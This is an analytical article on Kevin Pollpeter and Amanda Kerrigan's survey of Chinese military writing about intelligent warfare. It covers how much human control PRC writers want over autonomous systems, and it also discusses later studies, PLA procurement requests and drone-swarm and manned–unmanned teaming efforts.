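# Kevin Pollpeter on Chinese military views of autonomy, human control and human–machine teaming

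## Pollpeter's study and the Chinese articles behind it

Kevin Pollpeter is an American analyst of the Chinese military who trained as a Chinese linguist. As of April 2024 he was a senior research scientist at CNA, the research organization that runs the Center for Naval Analyses for the US Navy, according to CNA's staff page, *Kevin Pollpeter, Ph.D*. Before that he worked at the RAND Corporation, at the consultancy Defense Group Inc. and on a University of California project about Chinese innovation. He holds a doctorate in defense studies from King's College London. He works mainly on China's space program and information warfare, according to *Dr. Kevin Pollpeter*, a hearing biography from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress. AI is a smaller but long-standing part of his work. An earlier CNA profile, *Kevin Pollpeter*, lists autonomy, AI and drones among his fields and announces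 his appearance in February 2017 on a hearing panel about China's counterspace, unmanned and AI weapons.

Pollpeter's main publication on AI is *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare: A Preliminary Analysis* (October 2021), a 46-page survey of 52 Chinese articles on future war. The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. He wrote the study with Amanda Kerrigan, a CNA colleague who studies Chinese developments in AI, and with contributions from Andrew Ilachinski. Pollpeter and Kerrigan wanted to know how Chinese writers picture a war fought with AI and autonomous systems, how people and machines would interact in it, and what this means for the US military.

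### The third stage

Chinese military theorists divide modern war into stages by the technology that matters most. Mechanized warfare relies mainly on engines, armor and firepower. Informatized warfare adds networks and information systems that assist human fighters. In the third stage, *zhinenghua zhanzheng*, AI and autonomy become decisive. Pollpeter translates the term as "intelligent warfare", while many other analysts write "intelligentized warfare", which keeps the suffix *hua*, the Chinese counterpart of "-ize".

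Bresnick (2024) explains in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the stages overlap, so the PLA can pursue the third without having finished the first two. The political push came from Xi Jinping, who heads both the party and the Central Military Commission that commands the PLA. He called for faster "military intelligentization" in his report to the 19th Party Congress, which opened on October 18, 2017, the date of the earliest article in the survey. The 52 articles are largely attempts to supply the detail that Xi's slogan left out.

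### Terms

An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, though a pilot on the ground may be steering it the whole time. An autonomous system selects and carries out actions without a human directing each one. It doesn't have to be a vehicle, so software that assigned missiles to targets would qualify. A count of Chinese drones is therefore a poor guide to how much autonomy the PLA has.

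This literature separates the two parts of "command and control" (C2). Command is the authority to decide what forces do, and control is the means of directing them as they do it. If an officer orders a group of drones to search a strait, sets limits on what they may attack and then lets them operate on their own, the officer has kept command but given up most of the control. Most of the surveyed writers expect something close to this, as Pollpeter and Kerrigan read them.

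Much of the argument about speed rests on the OODA loop, US Air Force officer John Boyd's model of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that gets through the cycle faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. Computers can shorten every step, but as the rest of the cycle gets faster, the human decision accounts for more of the remaining delay.

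A second set of loop terms describes the human's role. For example, an air-defense gun may be able to find and track targets without help. If it fires only when an operator approves, the operator is in the loop. If it fires unless the operator stops it, the operator is on the loop. If it fires without anyone taking part in the decision, humans are out of the loop.

Human–machine teaming covers any division of military work, including decision-making, between people and AI systems. Manned–unmanned teaming is the narrower case of crewed platforms operating with unmanned ones, such as a piloted fighter escorted by drones. In decision support, AI sorts information or proposes options and a human decides.

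### How the survey worked

Pollpeter and Kerrigan used two search terms to collect 52 articles from six outlets affiliated with the party, the state or the PLA. The most recent article dates from December 1, 2020. They coded the articles by theme, recording which subjects each one covered, so that they could count how many articles discussed each subject.

*PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, published 36 of the 52 articles, or 69 percent. Other PLA-affiliated outlets bring the military share to 75 percent, and the remaining 13 articles came from civilian party and state media. More than a quarter of the articles had authors at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research institution for strategy and doctrine. Pollpeter and Kerrigan call the whole group "PRC writers", after the People's Republic of China, which is a careful label, since these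 people write in official outlets but do not necessarily state official policy.

Most of the writers never define intelligent warfare, so the study's description is Pollpeter and Kerrigan's own composite. PRC writers present intelligent warfare as a new and more advanced stage of war built on AI and autonomy. They expect it to combine human and machine intelligence, and they expect militaries to use AI in everything they do, from weapons to planning to logistics. Combining human and machine intelligence is the feature that matters most for questions of human control, but it is also the vaguest of the three, because it is compatible with almost any answer about whether the human or the machine decides.

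The writers say all this depends on data, algorithms and computing power. They put data first, and some call it the "new oil". Some also imagine war becoming a contest between rival algorithms. Computing power matters because an army would have to process large amounts of data in real time.

### What the articles are evidence of

Editors at a newspaper that answers to the Central Military Commission print only what they consider acceptable, so the sample is good evidence of the range of discussion permitted in these years. The PRC writers disagree with each other, notably on whether machines will one day replace humans in war altogether, so the leadership has probably not settled such questions. A large share of the writers are from the Academy of Military Sciences, whose researchers help to shape doctrine. This gives the articles some added weight, though it does not make them statements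 of doctrine.

Mayer (2025) turns to doctrine in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, arguing that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded from the Chinese articles they studied that the PLA had not yet reached an official consensus on the fundamental attributes of AI. The two conclusions are compatible, because a military can announce what the next era of war will be well before it has worked out how a commander is supposed to direct machines in it.

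The articles are a poor guide to what their authors privately believe. An officer writing in *PLA Daily* on a subject that Xi has personally endorsed has every reason to sound confident. The search terms may also skew the sample toward confidence, because they select articles that use the vocabulary of intelligent warfare. That favors theorists of future war over an engineer who writes about, say, the error rate of a target-recognition program. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concede that the articles they read give little attention to technical questions, but for these reasons that is not evidence that the PLA ignores them. Bresnick later looked specifically for Chinese views of the technological obstacles to intelligentized warfare.

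Press articles are least able to establish what equipment the PLA has in service. Procurement records are better evidence. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, reviewed thousands of requests for proposal that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, in which military units describe what they want suppliers to build. But these requests show demand, and may never lead to working systems. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, judges that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces. The experts whom Desmarais (2026) interviewed for Euronews also called the true extent unclear, despite China's public displays of autonomous drones and "robot dogs". Researchers across the field therefore face the same uncertainty about which systems are in service, and a better sample of newspaper articles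 would not have resolved it.

The 2021 study also has weaknesses of its own. Its notes give the number of articles that discuss certain themes, 31 or 34 of the 52 for some and 11 for another, but on human control, where numbers would be most useful, Pollpeter and Kerrigan write only of "most" writers and "a minority". That minority could be three articles or twenty. The theme counts would not settle the question, because an article that discusses human command may be for it or against it. The sourcing is also a little loose in places. Some notes cite texts from outside the sample, and notes 32 and 48 cite an unrelated book, presumably by mistake. These problems don't undermine the general picture, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any one sentence about how PRC writers in general see the matter.

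The articles are also old. The last one appeared more than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where both armies came to use drones in enormous numbers, and almost two years before ChatGPT was released. The PRC writers were theorizing about a kind of war they had hardly been able to observe, and AI has changed a great deal since they wrote.

### After the study

Pollpeter and Kerrigan kept reading the same press for a while. CNA's biweekly newsletter, *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), advertised the new study in its first issue on November 2. That issue highlighted the Zhuhai Airshow, where a state-owned manufacturer promoting its FH-97 drone claimed that it could operate fully autonomously in "denied" environments, where an enemy blocks communications or navigation. A December issue covered China's first position paper on regulating military AI, which Beijing's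 disarmament ambassador had presented at a UN conference, and a *PLA Daily* article on training officers to use AI in command. The article's author expected AI to cut the OODA loop to seconds.

The newsletter is useful because it covers material from after December 2020. But it is a news digest with no defined sample or counts, so it can provide later examples of an argument but can't show how common the argument had become.

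It also covered some practical material that the survey lacks. In issue 22, published on September 8, 2022, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2022) summarized an article by researchers at the China Institute of Command and Control on obstacles to military AI. The researchers named a shortage of people trained in both computer science and military operations, commercial AI that does not fully suit military use, and data that organizations cannot easily share. They used the US military as their example throughout, so the article is at best indirect evidence of the PLA's own difficulties. In the same issue, Pollpeter and Kerrigan announced a break in publication and said they hoped to return "at a later time".

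The two also appeared together on *How China Fights*, an episode of the US Army podcast The Convergence released on December 9, 2021. The episode has seven guests and runs 38 minutes, and its web page has show notes but no transcript. According to a short summary by Army Mad Scientist, the Army program behind the podcast, China integrates machines into military decision-making and puts more emphasis on obtaining good military data. Both points resemble the study's findings. The summary also calls China the most technologically sophisticated adversary of the United States, but it doesn't attribute any of these points to particular guests.

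The newsletter's last issue seems to be Pollpeter's latest published work on military AI. His April 2023 testimony to Congress's China commission, *PRC Space and Missile Capabilities*, has no bearing on AI. Others have continued the work. At CNA, Ditter (2025) examined Chinese thinking about drone swarms in *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare*. At RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) again studied the PLA's own publications in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, more than five years after the last article in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample.

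## Whether humans stay in command of machines

Thirty-four of the 52 surveyed articles discuss human–machine teaming. According to Pollpeter and Kerrigan, most PRC writers want humans to stay in command. They want firm human control at the strategic level, where leaders decide whether to fight and for what, but would give machines a good deal of freedom at the tactical level, where units find and attack particular targets. A minority expects people to lose even this looser control because combat will become too fast and complex for the human brain.

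### The case for human command

The majority gives four reasons, which support quite different amounts of human control. One is that machines still need people to design and manage them. This is true, but it mostly concerns work done before combat. An engineer who wrote targeting software two years before a strike contributed to the strike but didn't command it. Writers who would leave the fighting to machines can fully accept this reason, since they also expect people to supply the goals, software and data.

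The writers also describe war as a contest between human wills. A government fights to make another government give something up, and the machines on either side have no stake in the outcome. That is a good reason for people to decide when a war starts, what counts as winning and when to stop, but it has little bearing on whether a person or a machine should aim a missile.

The claim that machines lack creativity and cunning is about technology, and it has held up least well. It also appears in Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), a separate study of the Chinese debate by an analyst at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. Iida cites Wang Ronghui of the PLA's Army Academy of Armored Forces, who argued in 2019 that machines cannot surpass human creativity or flexibility.

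In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with several moves that surprised experts. The Academy of Military Sciences held a workshop on the match the next month, according to *Artificial intelligence is changing every aspect of war* (2019), an article that BillK reposted to a mailing list. One lesson Chinese strategists drew was that an AI could devise better stratagems than a human player. But Go is easier for a program than war is, because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and the program can play as many practice games as it needs. AlphaGo's win is strong evidence that machines can be creative, but much weaker evidence that one could deceive an enemy general.

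Finally, the majority argues that humans are better at finding a machine's weak points, which matters when someone has to work out how to fool or disable an enemy's autonomous systems. A contributor to *PLA Daily* (March 2021), writing about precision strikes, expected experienced judgment to help locate the "source of wisdom" of a dispersed autonomous force, so that missiles could hit its "machine brain". This justifies keeping clever people in the command post, but they could do this work without approving every shot.

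The four reasons therefore make a fairly strong case for human control over the aims of a war, but a weak one for human approval of each attack. They support the majority's position, which is strict about human control at the highest level and loose at the lowest, better than they support a demand for human control at every level.

### "People, not things"

An older doctrine underlies these reasons. In May 1938, with China fighting a better-armed Japan, Mao Zedong gave the lectures published as "On Protracted War" in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*. In their best-known sentence on weapons, Mao said that weapons are important but that "it is people, not things, that are decisive". His reason was that people necessarily wield military and economic power, according to the passage that the quotation site Kwize reproduces from the 1964 *Quotations from Chairman Mao Tse-tung*.

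That reason makes the doctrine an argument as well as a slogan. A rifle does nothing until someone picks it up, so that person's courage and skill matter a great deal. Autonomous weapons challenge this reasoning because, although people still build them and send them out, nobody wields them when they attack.

Few writers in the official press address this difficulty. In June 2022 CNA's newsletter, *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, summarized a *PLA Daily* article by an officer of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force, who quoted Xi as saying that humans are the decisive factor in winning wars and that this will never change. The officer based the point on the PLA's Marxist ideology and added that unmanned systems would always rely on humans to some degree. The officer concluded that the armed forces must keep attending to morale, technical competence and political indoctrination.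 This advice concerns the care of soldiers and leaves open how much a machine may do alone. The same issue covered three other *PLA Daily* contributors who expected AI-enabled weapons to analyze situations and make decisions independently.

The doctrine also appears in technical settings. *Artificial Intelligence and unmanned warfare* (2018), a paper given at a conference in Nanjing, asserts in its abstract that humans will always be the rule makers, initiators and controllers of war.

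Jia (2020), a philosopher of technology at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, attacks this habit in *现代化战争中的人和装备* ("People and Equipment in Modernized War"), complaining that his compatriots treat the principle as dogma when it should be a method of reasoning. Jia asks which people are supposed to be decisive. Those who operate weapons were decisive when people fought with swords, Jia argues, but they are the first soldiers that intelligent warfare will make redundant. Those who design weapons do not fight, and those who own them can start wars, but both sides have owners. Jia therefore concludes that the equipment decides the result.

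The last step doesn't work because both sides have equipment as well, so the objection that rules out the owners should also rule out the weapons. Jia is still right to ask *which* people, because "humans decide" could refer to a drone operator, a programmer or the chairman of the Central Military Commission. He published in an academic journal of engineering studies, where writers evidently have more room to question the doctrine than in *PLA Daily*. In the military press, the doctrine looks more like an orthodoxy whose conclusion writers can't reject, though they can decide what it requires and have made wide use of that freedom.

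### The speed argument

The minority starts from Boyd's OODA loop. His experience in the Korean War shaped the theory, as the Hudson Institute recounts. American F-86 fighters beat MiG-15s that climbed and turned better, partly because the American pilots could see more from the cockpit. The minority takes Boyd's emphasis on speed further and argues that human decisions cause delay, because people can no longer keep up as AI shortens decisions from seconds to milliseconds.

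The move to milliseconds matters to the argument because an operator who has several seconds can approve an attack, or at least stop one. People take a sizable fraction of a second just to react to a signal, so at millisecond speeds an operator on the loop is as useless as one in it, and people can influence the attack only through decisions they made beforehand.

In May 2021, after the survey's period, a contributor to *PLA Daily* (2021) wrote that the OODA cycle had shortened from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones that could both find and strike targets made it almost instantaneous. The contributor wrote that decisions based on a commander's experience alone now look slow-witted.

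The last figure in the series undercuts the conclusion that humans have to leave the decision-making. Crews on the ground operated the armed drones that Azerbaijan made famous in that war, and a person still decided when to fire. The drones were faster because the same aircraft carried both the camera and the missile. The figures also appear to mix the time needed to plan a whole air campaign with the time one drone needs to attack one vehicle. Even a perfect algorithm would not remove the time a fleet needs to cross a strait.

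The argument is sound for some tasks, such as missile defense and the defense of computer networks, which can require responses faster than any person can give. A military that insists on human approval there may lose. The minority goes further and expects humans to end up supporting the machines. A contributor to *PLA Daily* came close to this view in February 2020, writing that informatized war has humans in the loop while intelligent war has "data in the loop". The writer wanted people to become assistants to autonomous systems, but specifically in cleaning data, searching for information and recognizing patterns, so a general could still choose the targets.

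The minority of writers who think machines can eventually take humans entirely "out of the loop" cite AlphaGo as evidence. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, connected the program's wins over Lee and then over Ke Jie, the Chinese world champion, with the Chinese military's interest in intelligentized warfare. Li Minghai of China's National Defense University went furthest among the writers Iida cites, predicting in 2019 that neural networks would deepen their self-awareness and make strategic decisions entirely without people. But for the nearer term, Li described humans making the high-level decisions that call for artistry while machines do the computing. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, since some writers hold the majority view for now and the minority view for later.

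One can also answer the speed argument while accepting its premises. In May 2020, a contributor to *PLA Daily* warned that human supervision could weaken greatly or disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions. If AI shortens one side's decisions, its opponent has less time to respond and more reason to strike first. The writer called the race to adopt military AI a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does what is safer for itself and all of them end up in more danger. On this account, machine speed may help win a battle but also make war more likely. This doesn't show how any one military could slow down safely, however, because a country that keeps humans in the loop while others don't is still at a disadvantage.

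### How much control, at which level

Yuan Yun and two co-authors made the clearest attempt to say where machines should take over in an April 2019 *PLA Daily* article. Iida identifies them as researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences. They would give AI the central role in tactical decisions, including choosing targets and authorizing attacks, and specifically in air, missile and network defense. At the campaign level, which links battles into a larger operation, commanders could hand over part of the planning and resource allocation. At the strategic level, AI would only assist. People would keep control of personnel, when fighting starts and ends, and weapons that can cause mass casualties.

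As exceptions, Yuan and co-authors say humans should directly command even tactical actions that are politically sensitive, have special objectives or take place in a complex environment. These exceptions are sensible but hard to apply. Somebody has to notice that a situation is sensitive before the machine fires, but the decision was delegated because nobody had time to look. Also, almost any engagement in a conflict over Taiwan would be politically sensitive.

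Suppose a commander wants armed drones to destroy an air-defense radar on a coast. Pollpeter and Kerrigan report a strict position, in which people keep control throughout, and a much looser one, in which people only set the goals and provide the software and data. In between, they cite Dong Wei and Gao Kai (the study prints their names in inconsistent order) for dividing the work between people and machines. The March 2021 article in *PLA Daily* describes one such division for precision strikes, in which people must decide whether, when and how to strike, and AI can then run much of the operation. The middle column below follows that article, and the step-by-step entries in all three columns extend general positions to this mission.

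| Step | Strict human control | Divided labor | Humans set only goals, software and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the target | A human chooses, with machine advice | A human decides whether, when and how to strike | The machine chooses a target that serves the goals |
| Deploy | A human directs the drones | AI plans the mission and may show the plan to a commander | The machine sends the drones |
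| Search | Sensors search and a human confirms what they find | The machine searches | The machine searches |
| Fire | A human approves each shot | The machine fires under the earlier decision, and a human may intervene | The machine fires |
| Assess damage | A human judges the result | The machine reports and a human decides on any new strike | The machine judges the result and may strike again |

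Suppose the enemy has moved the radar next to a hospital since the commander gave the order. Under strict control, the person who approves the shot has a chance to notice. In the middle column, that chance depends on the data link. The March 2021 writer wanted commanders to be able to choose, after launch, between managing the weapon and leaving it alone, but jamming could force them to leave it alone. In the right-hand column, the hospital is safe only if someone thought of such cases when preparing the software. Under jamming, however, drones that need approval for each shot may be unable to fire at all.

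A PRC writer could describe any of the three columns as human command, even the last, since people chose the goals. The finding that most writers want humans in command therefore doesn't rule out as much machine autonomy as it seems to.

It is also unclear who held the strict position in the first column, because Pollpeter and Kerrigan's footnote for it cites a 1998 chapter by the historian Wang Gungwu about overseas Chinese, apparently in error. The intended source may be Wang Ronghui, whom Iida credits with placing humans at the core of the OODA loop. Citation software could have confused the two because they share a surname, but Wang is among the most common surnames in China, and this is only a guess.

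Iida's overall reading agrees with Pollpeter and Kerrigan's. He found a firmly entrenched view that humans should have the final say at the higher levels, but no consensus in the continuing argument over how to divide the rest. Chinese writers did not even have a settled term for joint human–machine decisions. The agreement supports Pollpeter and Kerrigan's interpretation of the debate, but it adds little assurance that their sample represents the PLA, because Iida also relied heavily on *PLA Daily* from the same years.

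### *PLA Daily* from 2018 to 2026

Lim (2026) made a much larger count in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and selected roughly 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. The number of articles stating outright that a human commander has the last word when forces use AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

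Most of that 3.4-fold rise reflects the growth of the subject. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so those asserting the commander's authority went from 4.7 to 6.1 percent of AI coverage. The number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the assertion became only slightly more common where one would expect to find it. The counts are good evidence that the newspaper has not dropped the position as its enthusiasm for AI has grown, but poor evidence that it has become more insistent.

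Lim matched keywords and nearby phrases in the full text, without classifying the articles by hand. An article counted if it explicitly gave the final decision or responsibility to a human, in language such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". Lim cautions that such numbers measure how often the paper frames an issue in a certain way and cannot replace a close reading. Depending on its exact rules, a keyword search could wrongly count the February 2020 article about "data in the loop" as support for human control, because it uses the phrase "human in the loop" to describe the kind of war that its author expected to end. Lim also gives no matching count of articles that favor removing humans, so the figures can't show whether that minority has grown.

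The reason Lim finds most often is not among the four above. These writers argue that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war, because nobody can hold an algorithm to account. This argument is better than the one about creativity because no improvement in the technology refutes it. But responsibility does not require approval of every shot, since a commander can answer for a machine he or she has released, much as commanders already answer for subordinates they can't see.

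These defenses of human command use operational language more than 20 times as often as they use the language of party control. This is evidence that the position is more than recited ideology, although Lim warns that professional and political arguments are hard to separate in a party army.

### AI as a remedy for weak commanders

Lim's larger thesis is about what Xi wants from the machines. On January 24, 2026, China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Nine officers had already lost their posts at a party meeting in October 2025, in a wave of purges that the China Leadership Monitor traces to July 2023. Only one of the six generals named to the commission in 2022 remains, and he has spent his career in discipline and personnel work, according to CSIS's *Assessing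 Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*.

Lim argues that the purges reflect distrust of human commanders and that the turn to AI reflects a hope that machines will compensate for them. The idea of compensation comes from Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, who used procurement requests to argue in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that China's leaders may look to decision-support systems to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim found almost no support in *PLA Daily* for replacing commanders' judgment in this way.

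Pollpeter and Kerrigan had looked for something similar five years earlier. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Decision-support software looks like an obvious remedy for at least three of these failings, but none of the articles they surveyed proposed it.

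The two omissions deserve different weight. The PLA's press has criticized officers as incapable for years, so a writer in 2020 could probably have recommended AI as a remedy without much danger. Nobody in the sample did, which is modest evidence that the idea was not prominent. But nobody could write in the Central Military Commission's newspaper in 2026 that the commission's chairman had purged his best generals and needed software to replace them, so the absence of that claim doesn't help show whether Lim is right. The procurement requests show that the PLA wants decision-support tools, but a military with excellent officers would want them too, so Xi's motive remains an inference.

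If Xi is making this bet, Lim sees a practical flaw in it. Decision-support systems depend on reports about readiness, logistics and personnel, which frightened officers have reason to inflate. Targeting systems that learn mainly from sensor data are less exposed to this problem. *PLA Daily* has published some 340 articles that connect AI with data quality or related subjects, and it used the term for data fabrication 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six times in all of 2025. But Lim found no article that connected pressure from the purges to bad data for military AI. That may be because nobody at the newspaper has seen the connection or because nobody can print it, and Lim acknowledges that open sources can't settle which.

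## How humans and machines would divide the work of war

Chinese writers expect people and machines to work together both in the command post and in the field. In the command post, software would help officers understand a battle and plan their next moves. In the field, unmanned systems would do much of the scouting and shooting, sometimes alongside crewed ships and aircraft. Progress in one area is little evidence of progress in the other, since an army could fly thousands of remotely steered drones while its generals still planned on paper maps.

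### AI in the command post

Suppose a hostile fleet leaves port and may be heading for a strait that the PLA is blockading. PRC writers expect software to gather data from satellites, radars, ships and drones and fuse it by working out which reports concern the same vessel. The software then describes the situation, including the types of ships and where they are going, and predicts what the enemy will do. Finally, it offers the commander plans for several contingencies, such as the fleet splitting up or turning back. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite Lu Zhisheng, who wrote in *PLA Daily* in October 2018 that command systems will supply such information and plans without replacing the commander.

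The commander formally makes the decision, but every earlier step limits the available choices. If the software mistakes a fishing fleet for warships, every plan it offers will be for fighting warships, and choosing carefully among those plans won't expose the error. An officer with an hour to decide can ask the staff for another plan, but one with ten seconds can only accept the machine's option or do nothing, so the machine has in effect decided. To keep control of the decision, a commander needs enough time to consider something the machine did not propose, and some information that did not come through the machine.

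Some writers expect AI to cross this line in stages. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132 mentioned the military use of AI. Forty discussed decision-making, and 27 discussed unmanned weapons.

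The articles describe three phases. In the first, a language model trained on accounts of past wars, including ancient ones, answers a commander's questions about similar cases. In the second, the model takes the commander's guidance and writes reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually the whole operational plan. In the third, AI is used throughout planning and combat and dominates decisions on the battlefield. Much of the handover from humans to AI would probably happen in the second phase, although it sounds modest. The commander's guidance might be a page long and the model's plan several hundred, and a staff that has stopped writing plans will gradually get worse at judging them.

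As evidence that AI will reach the last phase, writers cite a language model that outscored 90 percent of the people taking the US bar exam, and conclude that AI could surpass most commanders. They also cite AlphaZero, a program that beat AlphaGo after learning only from games against itself. But war doesn't have known correct answers like an exam or allow unlimited practice games like Go. A military that wants a machine to learn by practice has to build a simulation, and the machine will learn whatever the simulation's builders assumed.

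According to Nouwens, PLA researchers hope that AI-enabled simulations will train troops who lack combat experience and also generate data for an eventual "command brain". But a force without recent experience of war would also have to judge whether the simulated wars were realistic. Nouwens thinks AI-enabled command is a long way off and lists political risk, bias, unreliability and shortages of trustworthy data and talent among the obstacles. Even so, Nouwens thinks continuing corruption in the high command could lead the leadership to seek such systems to bypass disloyal officers, an idea close to Lim's.

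Takagi argues that PLA writers know the dangers of AI but are betting on it anyway, because they expect it to create new forms of war in which the present problems no longer matter. They compare these problems to London's horse manure, which seemed an insoluble problem until cars replaced horses. The comparison is poor because cars removed the source of the manure, while relying more on AI will increase a force's need for good data.

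Takagi also concludes that the PLA knows its reforms may rest on an overestimate of the technology. The articles do not support a claim that strong, since a contributor who lists ChatGPT's faults does not speak for the planners who set budgets. In Takagi's two historical examples, theorists were wrong to think bombing alone could win wars, but Germany used a new tank doctrine to defeat a French army that had more and better tanks. Takagi therefore leaves open whether the reforms will succeed.

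### What the PLA has tried to buy

Probasco and colleagues drew on more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests, and those for decision support match the sequence above fairly well. Some are for software that collects news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension abroad. At least one is for help with "programmatic planning" for operational-level commanders who have to respond to major events. Others are for combining intelligence from several sources about a target's location.

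The US military divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, selecting a weapon and a time, engaging, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's requests for targeting software concerned finding, fixing and tracking, and a few concerned damage assessment, all steps that inform a decision to fire. Hardly any concerned selecting the weapon or engaging, where human control matters most.

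The sample can't show whether the PLA wants to keep those steps for people. It contains no classified documents and no requests for major weapons, and software that selects and fires weapons is the kind a military would buy in secret or as part of a missile system. Most of the requests also had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they look more like experiments than purchases for the whole force. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by function, because many cover several, and they omit citations to individual documents, which are no longer online, so other researchers will have trouble checking which functions are most common.

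PLA units want these tools now, which is consistent with Nouwens's view that AI-enabled command is far off. A unit can buy a program that tracks ships or summarizes foreign news long before anyone knows how to combine such programs into a system that could run a campaign.

### Four ways to use unmanned systems

The surveyed writers agree that AI will reduce the need for people on the battlefield. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found four types of unmanned operation in the articles:

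- In a lone wolf operation, a single unmanned system works independently. The writers say little more about it.
- In a Trojan horse operation, unmanned systems move secretly to a preset position in order to achieve surprise.
- In a swarm operation, a large number of cheap platforms coordinate with each other.
- In a mothership operation, a larger platform carries and commands smaller ones, in a mix of manned and unmanned systems, and launches them in a saturation attack, which presents more targets than the defenders can engage.

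These operations need different amounts of autonomy. A machine hidden on the seabed near an enemy port can't communicate often without risking discovery, so it has to make many choices alone. Nobody can steer a thousand drones individually, so a swarm has to coordinate itself, but a person can still decide whether it attacks. A mothership can keep a crew fairly close to the drones, which makes them easier to supervise.

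Swarms receive the most attention. Tao Liang, writing in the party newspaper *Study Times* in 2018, imagined thousands of cheap drones exhausting an enemy's expensive defenses, and predicted "wars of attrition of swarms". Ditter describes a 2022 journal article in which Chinese researchers supported this idea with simulations by the US Naval Postgraduate School. In those simulations, eight drones attacked a destroyer equipped with the Aegis air-defense system, and an average of 2.8 got through.

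The opposing view is that AI will make each unit so effective that a military needs fewer units. Pollpeter and Kerrigan attribute this view to "some writers", but their note cites only one article, by Li Minghai. The two views are partly compatible, because a swarm of a thousand aircraft may need only a small unit of people to operate it. The views still differ on whether to spend money on many simple machines or a few sophisticated ones.

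Ditter describes a 2024 Chinese simulation in which researchers led by a PLA engineer modeled a blockade of an island shaped roughly like Taiwan, using only unmanned forces. These included high-altitude reconnaissance drones, strike drones, small drones to cover the gaps, and missiles that home in on radar. Adding more drones or better ones "did not necessarily yield better results". Once the force was large and varied enough, it could control the island and the waters around it. This suggests that the mix of weapons matters as well as the number, though the force required depends on how the researchers modeled the island's defenses.

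Technical writers also give human commanders a larger role than the word "swarm" suggests. In another 2022 article that Ditter describes, two PLA members and a civilian co-author planned unmanned support for an amphibious landing. A command ship directs the drones, helicopters and unmanned boats, which send images and data back to it for processing. This keeps people informed and in charge, but it also makes the force depend on its communications. Chinese plans for defeating enemy swarms exploit the same dependence. One proposal would start jamming a swarm's links to its ground stations and between its drones when it is still 50 to 200 kilometers from its target.

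### From tests to units

Chinese organizations have tested launching drones in large numbers. A 2020 report describes trials by a state-owned electronics group with a vehicle that could launch 48 fixed-wing drones, and in May 2021 state television showed a launcher for up to 200. An air force colonel told viewers that the second test was an important step toward a "true swarm", which implies that the PLA did not have one yet. Launching 200 drones together does not show that they can divide up targets or adjust when some are lost, which is harder.

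In July 2021 an amphibious brigade used what state television called a drone swarm to lead an island-landing exercise. In the broadcast, small rotary-wing drones scouted the enemy before the troops attacked. The magazine *Weapon* later wrote that some of the drones had carried jamming equipment and others had made suicide attacks. Ditter infers that PLA research on swarms for a Taiwan operation may be moving from theory to testing. This seems reasonable, but the footage can't show whether the drones coordinated themselves or followed a script.

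Work on manned–unmanned teaming has concentrated on fighter aircraft. CNA's *The Race for Sixth Generation Fighter Supremacy* (2025) finds that Chinese writers see teaming partly as a way to make up for inadequate autonomy, because they worry that drones on their own will respond badly to unfamiliar situations. A nearby pilot brings experience and intuition, while the drone is cheaper, feels no fear and can get closer to the target. On this reasoning, the PLA might form such teams because its drones can't yet be trusted alone, so wider use of these teams would not show that Chinese autonomy had matured.

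The best sign of progress so far is one maintainer's claim that a brigade in Anhui province had helped to validate methods for the J-20 stealth fighter to penetrate enemy defenses together with drones. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods* reports the claim. The institute, part of the US Department of the Air Force, says that combat units began taking part in such work as early as 2024 and judges that China's air force has "likely" made significant progress. Writing for the same institute in April 2025, Chen and Stewart had found no public evidence of operational swarm or manned–unmanned units. Both findings can be right, because a brigade may help to test a method years before any unit has the aircraft and training to use it in war.

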